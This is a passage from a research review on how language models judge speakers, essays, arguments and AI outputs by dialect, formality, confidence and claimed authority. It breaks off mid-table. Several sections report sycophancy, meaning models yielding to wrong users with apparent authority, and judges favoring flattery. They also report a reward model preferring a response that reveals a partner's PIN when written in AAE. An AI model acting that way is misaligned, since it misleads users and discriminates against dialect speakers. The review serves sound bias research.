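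Searches of recent papers found no test of how models released in the second half of 2026 judge speakers of different dialects. The newest models in the tests of speaker judgments described here, such as GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, date from 2025. The closest recent evidence is in *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026), which tested GPT-5.5 and several open models on math, logic, algorithm and planning problems written in both SAE and AAE. Every model family did worse on the AAE versions. Dialect therefore still affects newer models, but a model can fail to solve a problem in AAE without judging the person who asked it negatively.

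The 2025 figures are therefore at best a rough guide to the size of the dialect penalty in current models. Preferences about names reversed between GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 2024 models, and the dialect penalty could also change quickly if developers began to test for it.

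## Formality in the grading of answers and the weighing of arguments

Most of the AAE in dialect experiments is also casual, so the results don't show how a model would treat casual standard English. The experiments also mostly test how models judge the writer. A model that grades an exam answer or weighs an argument is supposed to judge the content, but the wording can still affect its verdict. Casual wording lowers the grades that two open models give to essays. The evidence on arguments is more mixed, partly because many experiments that seem to be about formality actually change how confident, polite or well qualified the writer sounds.

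### Sixty questions, four versions of each answer

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote a good answer in academic English to each of 20 mathematics problems, 20 Python programming tasks and 20 prompts for argumentative essays on social topics. They then rewrote each answer three times, once with spelling and grammar mistakes, once in casual language and once with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. The casual version of one algebra answer begins "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides", and the non-native version includes "2x is becoming 8".

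Two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, graded the versions separately, in whole points from 1 to 10. The prompt instructed them to grade only the content and not to take off points for grammar, style, informal language or nonstandard English, but they still took points off the essays.

| Rewrite of the essay | Llama 3.3 70B, mean loss | Llama 3.3 70B, d | Qwen 2.5 72B, mean loss | Qwen 2.5 72B, d |
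|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual language | 1.90 | 4.25 | 1.20 | 2.29 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 2.92 |
| Grammar and spelling mistakes | 0.60 | 1.19 | 0.30 | 0.64 |

All six losses were statistically significant, but only one of the 12 comparisons in mathematics and programming was. Qwen took an average of 0.40 points off mathematics answers with non-native phrasing. Every prompt included an instruction to ignore style, so the experiment can't show whether the instruction reduced the penalty.

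Mathematics provides weaker evidence than programming that casual wording has little effect on the models' grades. Both models gave nearly perfect grades to most of the mathematics answers, which left little room to penalize style, and their grades had almost no correlation with the researchers' own marks (0.00 for Llama and −0.04 for Qwen). In programming, the models' grades correlated somewhat with the researchers' marks (about 0.48), and casual wording still barely lowered the grades.

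### Two points off nearly every essay

For Llama and the casual essays, Jadhav and colleagues report a Cohen's d of 4.25, which they describe as rarely observed in behavioral research. This is a paired d, the mean loss divided by the standard deviation of the losses, so the standard deviation must be 1.90 / 4.25, or about 0.45 points. The d is so large partly because the losses were very similar from essay to essay.

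Because the grades are whole numbers, only two patterns of losses fit a mean of 1.90 and a d of 4.25 over 20 essays. Either 19 essays lost two points and one lost nothing, or 16 lost two points, three lost one and one lost three. Either way, at least 16 essays lost exactly two points. A penalty of two points out of ten matters a great deal to a student, and the very large d shows only that nearly every essay received it.

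Ranking the conditions by d would put them in the wrong order. Qwen's d for non-native phrasing (2.92) is higher than Llama's (2.30), although Qwen deducted fewer points. The same arithmetic shows that Qwen deducted exactly one point from 18 of the 20 essays it graded and none from the other two.

A small d can hide large losses on individual answers. Llama took an average of 0.35 points off the casual mathematics answers, which was not a significant difference (d = 0.26). The standard deviation of the losses was about 1.35 points, so they were very uneven. These figures would result if one answer lost six points, another lost one and the other 18 lost nothing. Other patterns would also fit, but all of them include a large loss for at least one answer. A school that looked only at the average would conclude that casual wording was safe in mathematics.

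### What casual rewriting does to an argument

Jadhav and colleagues intended the rewrites to preserve the content, but they report no independent check that the rewrites did so. Preserving content is easy in algebra, since "x = 4" can stay the same in a casual answer. An essay's argument depends on words like "although", "therefore" and "in most cases", which tend to disappear from casual prose. For example, "Although remote work reduces commuting, it may isolate newly hired employees" might become "remote work saves you the drive but new people get totally left out", which presents a possible harm as certain. A strict grader could fairly take off a point for that change, regardless of tone.

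Jadhav and colleagues' data fit two explanations for why essays lost points and mathematics answers did not. The essays' arguments may have been weaker, or style may influence a grade more when the grading is subjective, which is the explanation they prefer.

The rewritten essays all lost nearly the same number of points, which suggests that the models made a fixed deduction for style. If rewriting had accidentally damaged the arguments, some essays should have lost much more than others. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the scale is coarse. If the models gave most polished essays an 8 and most passable ones a 6, essays with different weaknesses would all lose two points.

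The essays with grammar and spelling mistakes are probably the best evidence that style itself affects grades. Such mistakes mostly don't change the reasoning, yet both models took off points for them despite instructions not to. But those losses were 0.60 and 0.30 points, about a third and a quarter of the losses for casual language. The rest of the penalty for casual language could come from tone, lost content or both. To find out, independent readers could list the claims and reasons in each version of an essay, and the analysis could use only pairs with matching lists.

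The answers also came from the researchers, not students. A real student who writes casually may do so in only some sentences, but these rewrites are casual throughout, with informal vocabulary and texting spellings such as "u". The two-point loss is best read as the penalty for a very casual essay.

### Formality, confidence, politeness and authority

Casual writing often sounds unsure and formal writing often sounds expert, so an experiment on formality has to separate it from confidence and apparent expertise. Each sentence below makes roughly the same claim with one quality changed.

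| What changes | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The bridge needs repairs. |
| More formal | The bridge requires remedial work. |
| More casual | That bridge needs fixing up. |
| Less confident | The bridge might need repairs. |
| More confident | The bridge definitely needs repairs. |
| More polite | Thank you for looking into this. The bridge needs repairs. |
| Claimed authority | I'm a structural engineer, and the bridge needs repairs. |

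Rephrasing "the bridge needs repairs" in formal or polite wording adds no information about the bridge. Hedging the claim or changing its source does matter, because "might need repairs" is a weaker claim than "needs repairs", and an engineer's opinion is better evidence than a passer-by's. A model that responds to these differences isn't necessarily being distracted by style.

In hiring, the closest controlled test varies confidence. Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, had seven models score answers to 100 interview questions, mainly for software engineering jobs. Each question had a confident answer and a hedged one with the same content, which added phrases such as "I think", "perhaps" and "it seems like". On a five-point scale, the confident answers averaged 3.276 and the hedged ones 2.610, about 20 percent lower. (The paper's abstract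 gives 25.6 percent, which takes the hedged score as the base.)

The models' written reasons changed too. When Llama 70B summed up its interviews, it praised the clarity of the answers in 8 of 11 confident interviews and in none of 11 hedged ones. It credited the candidate with at least a basic grasp of the technical material in 7 of the confident interviews and 2 of the hedged ones. So hedging lowered the model's estimate of what the candidate knew as well as its mark for communication.

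Kharchenko and colleagues chose hedges that were not meant to suggest ignorance, but a candidate who says an index "might" speed up a query commits to less than one who says it will. Their hedges also range from formal ("it appears that") to casual ("sort of"), so the experiment doesn't vary formality in any consistent direction. They list formality as a possible extension of the method. It is still unknown whether a model would mark down a confident but casual interview answer.

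They present hedging as a marker of gender because women hedge more than men in interviews. They cite 22.1 hedges per thousand words for women and 20.32 for men. Because this difference is small, a penalty measured on heavily hedged answers would be much larger than the gap it would produce between men and women.

### Patient messages with more emphasis or more doubt

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with ten physicians on medical triage, which means deciding how much care a patient needs and how urgently. The three yes-or-no decisions were whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether the patient should come in, and whether to order a test, referral or something similar. The patient messages came from a medical forum on Reddit and a set of synthetic cancer cases.

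GPT-4o rewrote the messages in two tones. The "colorful" version adds intensifiers, changing "My arms sometimes hurt" to "My arms really sometimes hurt". The "uncertain" version adds hedges such as "I think" and "maybe". The instructions for the colorful version were to preserve the conversational register, so the rewrites vary emphasis and confidence but leave formality roughly unchanged.

Emphasis can be medically relevant, since pain that "really" hurts may be worse pain, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis on only the cases where most physicians made the same recommendation before and after the rewrite. GPT-4o's accuracy on whether the patient should come in still fell from 96.0 to 86.6 percent when the message was hedged. Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on home care fell from 78.5 to 67.1 percent when the message was more emphatic. The physicians' accuracy changed by at most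 2.7 points.

The comparison with physicians is a little unfair to the models because it includes only cases in which most physicians kept their recommendations, which guarantees that physicians look consistent. Selecting the cases in which GPT-4o kept its recommendation would have made GPT-4o look consistent too. The drops do show that these models changed their recommendations on cases where most physicians did not.

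These results don't show that tone caused all of the change in accuracy. Rewrites that only switched or removed the patient's gender also made DeepSeek-R1-32B and Qwen2.5-32B much less accurate, so some models may be unstable under almost any rewriting. The experiment did not include a neutral paraphrase that kept the tone the same, which would have shown how much of the loss comes from rewording alone.

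Casual and formal cases can differ in more than formality, so comparing them does not isolate its effect. The physicians and all five models were least accurate on the Reddit posts. Gourabathina and colleagues attribute this to the posts' informal register, but people on Reddit also ask about different complaints from those in licensing exam questions. The same caution applies to *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), an earlier clinical collection whose cases differ in formality.

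### A false claim in 19 wordings

Some experiments on persuasion change formality separately. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) replaced 3,462 facts, such as the capital of France, with false alternatives and wrote each falsehood in 19 ways. The formal version of one is "The sovereign capital of the French Republic is London", and the casual version is "London's totally France's capital, duh". Other versions changed the stated certainty, the source or the grammatical form, generally one at a time.

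After reading the false statement, the model answered two questions, whether London is the capital of France and whether Paris is. It counted as accepting the falsehood only if it said yes to London and no to Paris, and as rejecting it only if it said the reverse. The researchers used only facts that the model had answered correctly without the statement. Their measure is

$$\text{context-following rate} = \frac{\text{accepted}}{\text{accepted} + \text{rejected}}$$

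If a model accepted 300 falsehoods, rejected 500 and gave inconsistent answers to 200, its rate would be 300 / 800, or 37.5 percent.

Du and colleagues ranked the 19 wordings for each of 16 small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Formal wording and appeals to an authority such as the World Factbook ranked significantly higher than chance, while weak certainty ("might be") ranked significantly lower. Casual wording and strong certainty ("definitely") did not differ significantly from chance.

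The result supports the idea that formal wording makes a claim more persuasive to these models, but not that casual wording makes it less so. It comes from comparing each wording with the whole set of 19, not from comparing formal and casual wording directly. The ranks show how consistently one wording beats the others, but not by how much.

Formality may not be the quality that matters. Another wording that ranked significantly high was informal and addressed the model as if it were a small child ("Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London"). Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" also did well. Perhaps all of these resemble a teacher telling a student something the student is supposed to accept. The experiment wasn't designed to test this, and the sentences differ in more than formality, since "Duh", for example, is mocking as well as casual.

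Larger Llama and Gemma models generally accepted fewer falsehoods than smaller ones, so the effect on the strongest current models could be much weaker.

### Sounding like an expert and claiming to be one

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. In *Sounding vs. Being an Expert*, Maraia, Zanzotto and Ranaldi (2026) tested separately whether a user's stated credentials and sophisticated register might encourage it. They used questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, in English and in regional varieties of Spanish and Portuguese. Some of the open models were more sycophantic when the user wrote in a sophisticated register than when the user stated credentials.

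This is the clearest sign that register can matter independently of claimed authority, though it holds for only some model families. The size of the effect also differed significantly between varieties of the same language, so a test in one variety of Spanish may not predict how a model treats another.

Studies disagree about how much stated expertise matters. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that models agree with users mainly because the user has stated an opinion, and that the user's claimed expertise has a negligible effect. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) objects that such tests describe the user's skill without giving institutional credentials. It adds that a model may discount "I am a professor" because any user can type it. Its prompts instead attribute the answer to somebody else, such as a board-certified physician, and it finds that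 models defer more to people of higher standing. The two results are compatible, and they fit Du and colleagues' finding that citing an outside authority makes a false claim more persuasive.

*It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) had users push back against a model's answers to economics questions neutrally, assertively, or as an expert in the field. Models were generally more likely to give way as the user's apparent authority rose. Greater apparent authority raised the general tendency to give way in Mistral 3.2 24B and Qwen2.5 32B, but in GPT-5.4 it only made yielding depend more steeply on how uncertain the model was. The assertive version changes the user's confidence and the expert version adds a claim of authority, but none of the three versions is designed to vary formality.

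### Vocabulary and politeness in a game of Werewolf

When a prompt contains little besides a stated belief, its wording can easily affect the model's judgment. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of wording in a setting with more evidence. Seven copies of a DeepSeek model played Werewolf, a party game in which two players are secretly wolves and the others try to identify them through discussion and vote them out. After each day of the game, the players rated one another's reliability from 1 to 10.

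In this version of the game, an agent first chooses a move in a fixed format, such as recommending that player 2 vote against player 1, and then puts it into words. The researchers could therefore reword the message without changing the move and replay the day from a saved point. They varied what they call linguistic range, from common words and simpler sentences at the low end to rarer and more varied words at the high end. For example, a player's "only real move" in a low-range message becomes "his sole substantive contribution" in the high-range version.

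The rewriting instructions prohibited changes in certainty, politeness or formality, but most readers would probably call "sole substantive contribution" more formal than "only real move". Range and formality overlap, and this experiment comes closest to testing formality with the speaker's confidence held constant.

The effects were small compared with the noise. Unedited replays changed 14.2 percent of the other players' votes, because the model doesn't always give the same answer to the same prompt. Compared with those replays, low range changed 2.1 percentage points more votes, high range 1.8 points more, and a neutral paraphrase 2.1 points fewer. Low range therefore changed 4.2 points more votes than the neutral paraphrase, and high range 3.9 points more. Neither difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and about half of each arises because the neutral paraphrase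 happened to change fewer votes than the unedited replays.

Li and colleagues also found that range had no effect on trust. The reliability scores moved by an average of 0.62 points in the unedited replays, and rewriting changed this figure by no more than about 0.03 points in either direction. They conclude that a speaker with limited range faces no trust penalty of practical importance.

The measure doesn't support that strong a conclusion, because it records how far a score moved but not whether it rose or fell. If chance already moves scores up and down by about 0.6 points, a consistent drop of 0.1 would hardly change the average distance. In their politeness experiment, for example, adding friendly phrases such as "let's stick together on this one" to a speaker's messages had no effect on the average distance, but a separate analysis of direction showed that the village players' trust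 in the speaker had fallen by 0.08 points. The drop may be due to chance, since the analysis was exploratory and did not correct for multiple tests, but the main measure could not have detected it. The main measure could also miss a penalty for limited range, though only a small one.

Li and colleagues took more care than most to separate the effect of politeness from that of confidence. They left out politeness that works by hedging, because it would also have made the speaker sound less sure. They also left out hints, after two human judges agreed that only 8 percent of the rewrites that used them had kept their meaning. They compared only blunt and friendly wording, and found no significant difference in the votes.

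These results come from one model playing one game, over a single day at a time. They suggest that wording matters less when a model has other evidence, such as who accused whom. Accent also seems to matter less to human listeners when they know how well a speaker can do the job.

### Replies that changed people's minds

Oppenheimer's readers marked down needlessly long words, so people respond to wording but don't simply reward formality. A model that responds to wording might therefore only be copying human readers. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) compared models with human readers using ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge any reply that changes it. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's mind. Eight models, including GPT-5.5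 and DeepSeek-V3, read each reply separately and judged whether it would change the poster's mind.

The models were wrong 41 to 46 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They agreed with one another considerably more than with the people, so if they were imitating human readers, they did it poorly.

Chen and colleagues then looked for features of the replies that were associated with success. They report that confident words such as "certainly" helped with people but not with models, but the evidence for a difference is thin. The odds ratio, which is above 1 when a feature is associated with success, was 1.07 for people and 1.01 for models. Only the figure for people was statistically significant, but that doesn't establish that the two figures differ. They also describe the models as favoring formatting such as bullet points, but the odds ratios were almost identical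 (1.06 for people and 1.05 for models).

The difference between people and models is more convincing for new material. Replies that used different words from the original post did better with people (1.15) and worse with models (0.91). This difference concerns the content of a reply at least as much as its style.

Models also seemed to give more weight than people did to credibility, which here includes personal experience, expertise and cited authorities. Replies that combined reasoning, emotion and credibility changed the poster's mind 57 percent of the time, while the models predicted 66 percent. Replies that relied on emotion alone succeeded 42 percent of the time, while the models predicted 24 percent, but there were only about 60 such replies.

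None of these features measures formality. The use of confident words is the closest to the confidence that other experiments varied, and credibility is the closest to claimed authority. The researchers also did not rewrite any replies, so a feature may correlate with success only because people who write that way tend to make better arguments. Rewriting each reply in a formal and a casual style would test the models directly, but comparing them with people would require new human readers, because the original posters saw only one version.

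The model's assigned role mattered much more than most of these features. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite played the original poster, it accepted a reply that had failed with the real poster in 37.6 percent of its judgments. The share was only 8.6 percent when it predicted the poster's reaction as an outside observer.

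## Dialect and register in models that score AI outputs

Developers also use language models to score text that other models wrote. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists several uses for these LLM judges: running benchmarks, collecting preference data, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and checking the quality of live products.

Evidence of a dialect penalty is more mixed for models that score AI outputs than for models that judge speakers. Reward models consistently prefer standard English to software-generated African American English (AAE), but they don't consistently prefer it to AAE written by people. Some evaluator models give higher scores to less common languages than to English.

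### How a scorer's preference spreads

When a benchmark uses a model as the judge, another model can rise in the ranking by writing the kind of English the judge scores higher, without giving better answers. When developers filter training data by score, the next model trains on less of the English that scored badly. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so even a slight bias toward one kind of English can build up.

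Suppose a reward model scores response A at 2.0 and response B at 1.7 when both are in SAE, and subtracts 0.5 from any response in AAE. The probabilities below are calculated from the difference between the two rewards, using the usual formula.

| Dialect of the responses | Reward for A | Reward for B | Probability that A wins | Responses above a cutoff of 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both SAE | 2.0 | 1.7 | 57% | Both |
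| A in AAE, B in SAE | 1.5 | 1.7 | 45% | B only |
| Both AAE | 1.5 | 1.2 | 57% | Neither |

When only the better of two responses is in African American English (AAE), the scoring model penalizes it enough to rank it below the other. If both are in AAE, the penalty cancels out and the better response ranks higher. A test that compares only responses in the same dialect would therefore miss the penalty, even though a filter with a fixed score cutoff would discard both AAE responses.

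*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) shows a reward changing a model's register during training. The model answered the same moral dilemmas early and late in training. The reward favored words of necessity such as "must" above all other features, and the answers shifted from exploring a dilemma to telling the reader what to do. Across all the register features, those the reward favored more tended to spread more (correlation 0.61). Bullet points spread even though the reward slightly disfavored them, so the reward doesn't explain every change. The experiment did not involve dialect.

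### Seventeen reward models and a translated benchmark

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models for bias against AAE. It used the 1,843 non-programming items in RewardBench, each a prompt with a better and a worse response. Software translated the prompts and both responses into AAE, using ten grammar rules and ten pronunciation rules that changed the spelling. In earlier checks, AAE speakers accepted the output of each grammar rule tested at least 91.4 percent of the time. The pronunciation rules scored 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning, but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

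A reward model gets an item right if it gives the better response the higher reward. All 17 models were less accurate in African American English (AAE), and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. Average accuracy fell from about 0.78 to 0.74, or roughly 70 more mistakes over the benchmark.

The drop shows that the models became worse at telling good responses from bad ones in AAE. It does not show that they prefer SAE, because both responses are in AAE and a constant penalty would cancel out, as in the last row of the example. One prompt asks for the PIN of the user's partner's iPhone. In SAE, one of the reward models favored a refusal, but in AAE it favored the response that gave the PIN. Errors like this could make a chatbot less safe for AAE speakers even if the reward model has no preference between the dialects. The main experiments don't compare AAE with typos or other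 disruptions, so they can't show how much of the drop is specific to AAE.

To test for a direct preference, Mire and colleagues compared the rewards for the SAE and AAE versions of the same text. On the translated benchmark, all 17 models favored SAE, with d between 0.44 and 1.03. They then repeated the test on 2,365 human-written pairs, including the 2,019 tweets that Groenwold and colleagues collected. Six models significantly favored SAE, nine significantly favored AAE, and two showed no significant difference, with d ranging from 0.34 in favor of SAE to 0.65 in favor of AAE.

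Mire and colleagues suggest that the results differ partly because tweets are unlike the responses that reward models normally score. The tweets also had no prompt, so the models scored them as replies to an empty message.

The direction of translation could matter too. The benchmark's text was translated from SAE into AAE, and the tweets from AAE into SAE. In both sets, more models favored the original than the translation. The models may therefore have been penalizing awkward rewriting, at least in part. A fairer test would use responses that AAE speakers wrote for this purpose, as Mire and colleagues also recommend.

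### Standard replies to AAE questions

Mire and colleagues tested which dialect the reward models favor by pairing each AAE prompt with an AAE and an SAE version of the same response. All 17 models gave the SAE version a higher reward, with d between 0.34 and 0.85. They also favored the SAE version after SAE prompts, with d between 0.39 and 0.96.

The dialect of the prompt therefore made little difference. For 13 of the 17 models, the preference for an SAE reply was slightly weaker after an AAE prompt, so these models showed at most a small tendency to match the user's dialect. Since the AAE replies came from the same translation software, the models may again have been reacting to unnatural wording. But whatever the reason, developers who train a chatbot with these rewards would push it toward SAE.

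Chatbots already seem to favor Standard American English (SAE), even when the user writes in African American English (AAE). *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports this preference in all six open-weight models it tested.

It isn't obvious that a chatbot should answer in AAE. Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Finch and colleagues in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used SAE. A reward model that favors SAE replies may therefore match many AAE speakers' preferences about how a chatbot should talk. The loss of accuracy on AAE text is harder to defend, because it means the reward model is worse at identifying the response that people prefer.

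### One answer to a question in two dialects

Yang found no consistent penalty in ten other reward models. The experiment used 1,200 reasoning problems in SAE and AAE, each with its correct answer. The question changed dialect but the answer stayed the same, so the gap for each problem is

$$\Delta r = r(\text{SAE question}, \text{answer}) - r(\text{AAE question}, \text{answer})$$

A positive gap means the same answer earns a higher reward when the question is in SAE. Averaged over the ten models, the gap was 0.43 for algorithm problems, 0.04 for mathematics, −0.08 for logic and −0.14 for planning. The mathematics gap was not significant, and d was between −0.25 and 0.25 for all four.

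These averages understate the effects in individual models, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. The models use very different reward scales, so the raw gaps are hard to compare. Dividing each model's t statistic by the square root of 1,200 converts its gap to a paired d. On this scale, the gaps range from 0.42 in favor of SAE questions to 0.31 in favor of AAE questions.

The nonprofit Ai2 built two of these reward models from different versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The one built from the base model, which was trained only to predict text, had a gap of 0.41, and the one built from the instruction-tuned version had a gap of −0.19. Yang concludes that instruction tuning reversed the dialect bias instead of removing it. But this is only one pair of models, and a third reward model, built from the instruction-tuned 70B Llama, had a gap of 0.03.

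Yang also scored single tokens, presenting each as the answer to "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens that occurred only in the AAE texts in three collections scored higher on average than those that occurred only in the SAE texts (d = 0.24). This is weak evidence of a preference for AAE. The AAE examples, "wanna" and "lil", are casual spellings that many people use, and the SAE examples are "Calculate" and "regardless". "Calculate" could score low simply because it is a poor answer to the question.

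The two studies may seem to conflict, but they scored different things.

| Experiment | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Mire and colleagues, accuracy | Dialect of the prompt and both responses | Which response should win |
| Mire and colleagues, replies | Dialect of the response | Prompt |
| Yang, full problems | Dialect of the question | Answer |
| Yang, single tokens | The token | Question |

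Yang's main experiment measures how the asker's dialect affects the reward, while the reply experiment measures the effect of the answer's dialect. Yang's results therefore neither confirm nor contradict the finding that reward models favor SAE replies. In the usual kind of training, a reward model compares several answers to the same question. If an AAE question lowers the reward for all of them equally, their ranking doesn't change. The gaps Yang found would matter more in a system that applies one cutoff to every user's conversations.

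### Toxicity ratings in sixty varieties

In *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024) tested LLM judges on many more varieties. They used machine translation and dialect software to convert English statements that people had rated for toxicity into 60 varieties from ten language groups, including nine kinds of Arabic and ten nonstandard dialects of English. A Bengali speaker from Dhaka also restated sentences in casual speech, which software transcribed.

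Three small open models, Aya-23, Phi-3 Mini and Mistral NeMo, rated each statement from 1 to 5. Faisal and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with the human ratings and used it to calculate three scores, which averaged 49.2 percent for agreement with people, 96.2 percent for consistency across dialects and 99.4 percent for consistency across languages. In the published version, Faisal and colleagues (2025) tested five models and again found that agreement with people was the most persistent problem.

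The two consistency scores are not comparable because they use different formulas. Dialectal consistency is 1 minus the average absolute difference in accuracy between the standard variety and each dialect. Multilingual consistency is 1 minus the variance of accuracy across languages, and the variance of numbers between 0 and 1 is always small. If accuracy is 0.6 in one variety and 0.4 in another, the dialect formula gives 80 percent and the language formula gives 99 percent. The higher score for languages therefore doesn't show that the models handle languages better than dialects.

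High dialectal consistency doesn't rule out a penalty for dialect. A model could rate half the statements correctly in standard English and a different half correctly in a dialect, and its consistency would be 100 percent. The formula also ignores the direction of errors, so it can't show whether dialect makes a statement seem more toxic. Törnberg's comparison of SAE and AAE messages is better evidence that dialect can have this effect.

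Robustness depended on the model. Dialectal consistency was about 98 percent for Aya-23 and Phi-3 Mini but 92 percent for NeMo, which did worst on Latvian and Finnish. All three models were most accurate on the standard variety of English, but in several other language groups accuracy was highest on a nonstandard variety. Some of these differences may come from translation errors, since a mistranslated insult may no longer match its original rating.

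### Higher scores for less common languages

Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, found that evaluators tended to give higher scores to languages that are rarer in their training data, the opposite of what we would expect if they marked down whatever was unfamiliar. They gave four LLM judges and four reward models the same prompts and responses in 23 languages, with professional translations for every language except English. On a five-point scale, the judges' average scores were 3.71 for Hindi, 3.25 for English and 3.20 for Italian. Among the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's score and its share of web pages was −0.81.

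Accuracy on pairs of responses doesn't reveal this difference or a constant dialect penalty. The reward model Skywork-LLaMA-8B picked the better response in 93 percent of English safety pairs and 87 percent of Ukrainian ones. With the same cutoff for both languages, it accepted 23 percent of the English responses and 67 percent of the Ukrainian ones. A safety filter built on this model would let through far more harmful text in Ukrainian than in English.

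Zhou and colleagues scored only the worse response from each pair, because the better ones tended to cluster near the top of the scale. An evaluator that understands Hindi less well might miss the faults in a bad answer and score it too high, but it might also miss the strengths of a good answer. The results therefore show that evaluators are more lenient toward flawed answers in some languages, but not that those languages receive higher scores in general.

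Zhou and colleagues also measured how unexpected each response was to the underlying model. Languages with more unexpected text received higher rewards, but within a single language, more unexpected chat responses usually received lower rewards. AAE is rarer than SAE in training data but belongs to the same language, so we can't tell from these results whether its unfamiliarity would raise or lower its scores.

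Side-by-side judgments give the opposite result for languages. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) gave judges an English answer and an answer in another language to compare. Most judges preferred the English one whether or not it was correct, and the language of the answer mattered more than the language of the question. Both findings can hold, because a judge might give a flawed Hindi answer a generous score when rating it alone, then choose the English answer when comparing the two. The test format also mattered for SAE and AAE.

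### Jargon in preference models

The closest controlled test of register in these models concerns jargon. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested four reward models on 100 questions people had asked chatbots. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to each question with technical terms, then rewrote the result in everyday words. In the paper's example, the plain version says that exercise "helps maintain healthy blood pressure", while the jargon version refers to "hemodynamic homeostasis". Both texts in each pair are rewrites, so the design avoids comparing an original with a translation.

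The reward models chose the jargon version 47.5 percent of the time, while people chose it 20.9 percent of the time. The models therefore showed little overall preference for or against jargon, whereas most people disliked it. The models disagreed with the human majority on more than half the pairs. If the two sets of choices were unrelated, these percentages would produce disagreement on about 49 percent of pairs, so the models' choices predicted people's preferences no better than chance.

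The training data may be part of the reason. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of responses from the preference data used to train these reward models. When only one response in a pair contained jargon, annotators had chosen that response 54.4 percent of the time. In ordinary responses, technical terms often accompany real knowledge, so an annotator may choose a response for its content while the reward model learns to score jargon higher. When people compared versions that differed mainly in jargon, they usually chose the plain one, much like Oppenheimer's readers.

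Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. The models differed from people most on long and vague answers, and they favored flattery much more than people did.

Jargon and formality are different. "The payment will arrive on Tuesday" is more formal than "you'll get paid Tuesday", but it contains no technical terms. A reward model could give no weight to jargon and still score the casual sentence lower. *RewardExplainer* (2026) hints that some reward models respond to formality. In 50 pairs of responses scored by RM-Mistral-7B, it identified "polished or prestigious language" as one of six features that the model may reward inappropriately. The same model had the strongest preference for SAE on the translated benchmark of Mire and colleagues (d = 1.03), but almost none on the human-written pairs (d = 0.08). It may favor polished writing more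 than SAE as a dialect.

A direct test would give reward models and judges the same answer in formal and casual standard English, with the length held constant. Formal wording often takes more words, so without this control a preference for longer answers could look like a preference for formal ones. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of the five judges it tested favored longer responses, although Claude Sonnet 4 favored shorter ones.

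### The formal default

Models already write more formally than people do in several settings. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays by models had a 14 percent higher share of nouns and a 33 percent higher share of adjectives than essays by people. When three models edited people's drafts, they cut pronouns by 40 to 60 percent, which made personal accounts read more like academic prose. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026) found that emails by models were mostly formal and empathetic, while people's emails varied much more. Models that rewrote people's emails pushed them toward the same style.

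Reward models are only one possible cause. *The Deontic Gap* (2026) attributes part of the pattern to the formal published text that all developers train on. It found that models use verbs of obligation less than people do, and formal writing also tends to use fewer of them. When giving advice, all eleven models it compared used these verbs much less often than people did, which would be a surprising coincidence if each developer's own training choices were responsible.

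Later training seems to matter as well. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) cites an experiment by Reinhart and colleagues in which Llama's writing was much closer to people's before instruction tuning than after. Instruction tuning usually means training on example answers, so this result doesn't show that the reward model caused the change.

Some reward models also respond to the style of particular language models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how much more likely each response was under one language model than under others, then compared this with the response's reward. For some individual models, this measure of style was associated with 4 to 16 percent of the variation in how responses ranked, though the average was only about 1 percent. If the styles that earn higher rewards are also formal, training on those rewards would reinforce models' existing formality.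 Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model with rewards that differ only in how they score casual English, then comparing how the copies write.

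## Prejudice, unfamiliarity or noise as the cause

A model that rates AAE speakers as less intelligent may have learned a stereotype about them. It might also give lower scores to any text it predicts poorly, or to any text that doesn't look like edited English. Researchers test these explanations mostly by comparing a model's judgments of AAE with its judgments of other unusual text, such as other dialects and sentences full of typos. The evidence suggests that older models had learned a stereotype and also reacted to nonstandard text in general, but it is less clear for current models.

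### Three explanations and what they predict

According to the stereotype explanation, models learn from their training text to associate African American English (AAE) with certain traits, which makes them more likely to attribute those traits to AAE speakers. The unfamiliarity explanation is that models give lower scores to text with high perplexity, meaning text they predict poorly, either because they favor predictable text or because they misunderstand less predictable text. AAE is scarce in training data, so models predict it less well. According to the noise explanation, models mark down every visible departure from edited English, including dialect grammar, slang and typos.

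Unfamiliar text and unedited text often overlap, but not always. Models should predict "gonna" easily because it is so common online, though an editor would change it. A sentence from a manual of church law can have no errors and still be hard to predict.

| Comparison | Stereotypes | Unfamiliarity | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
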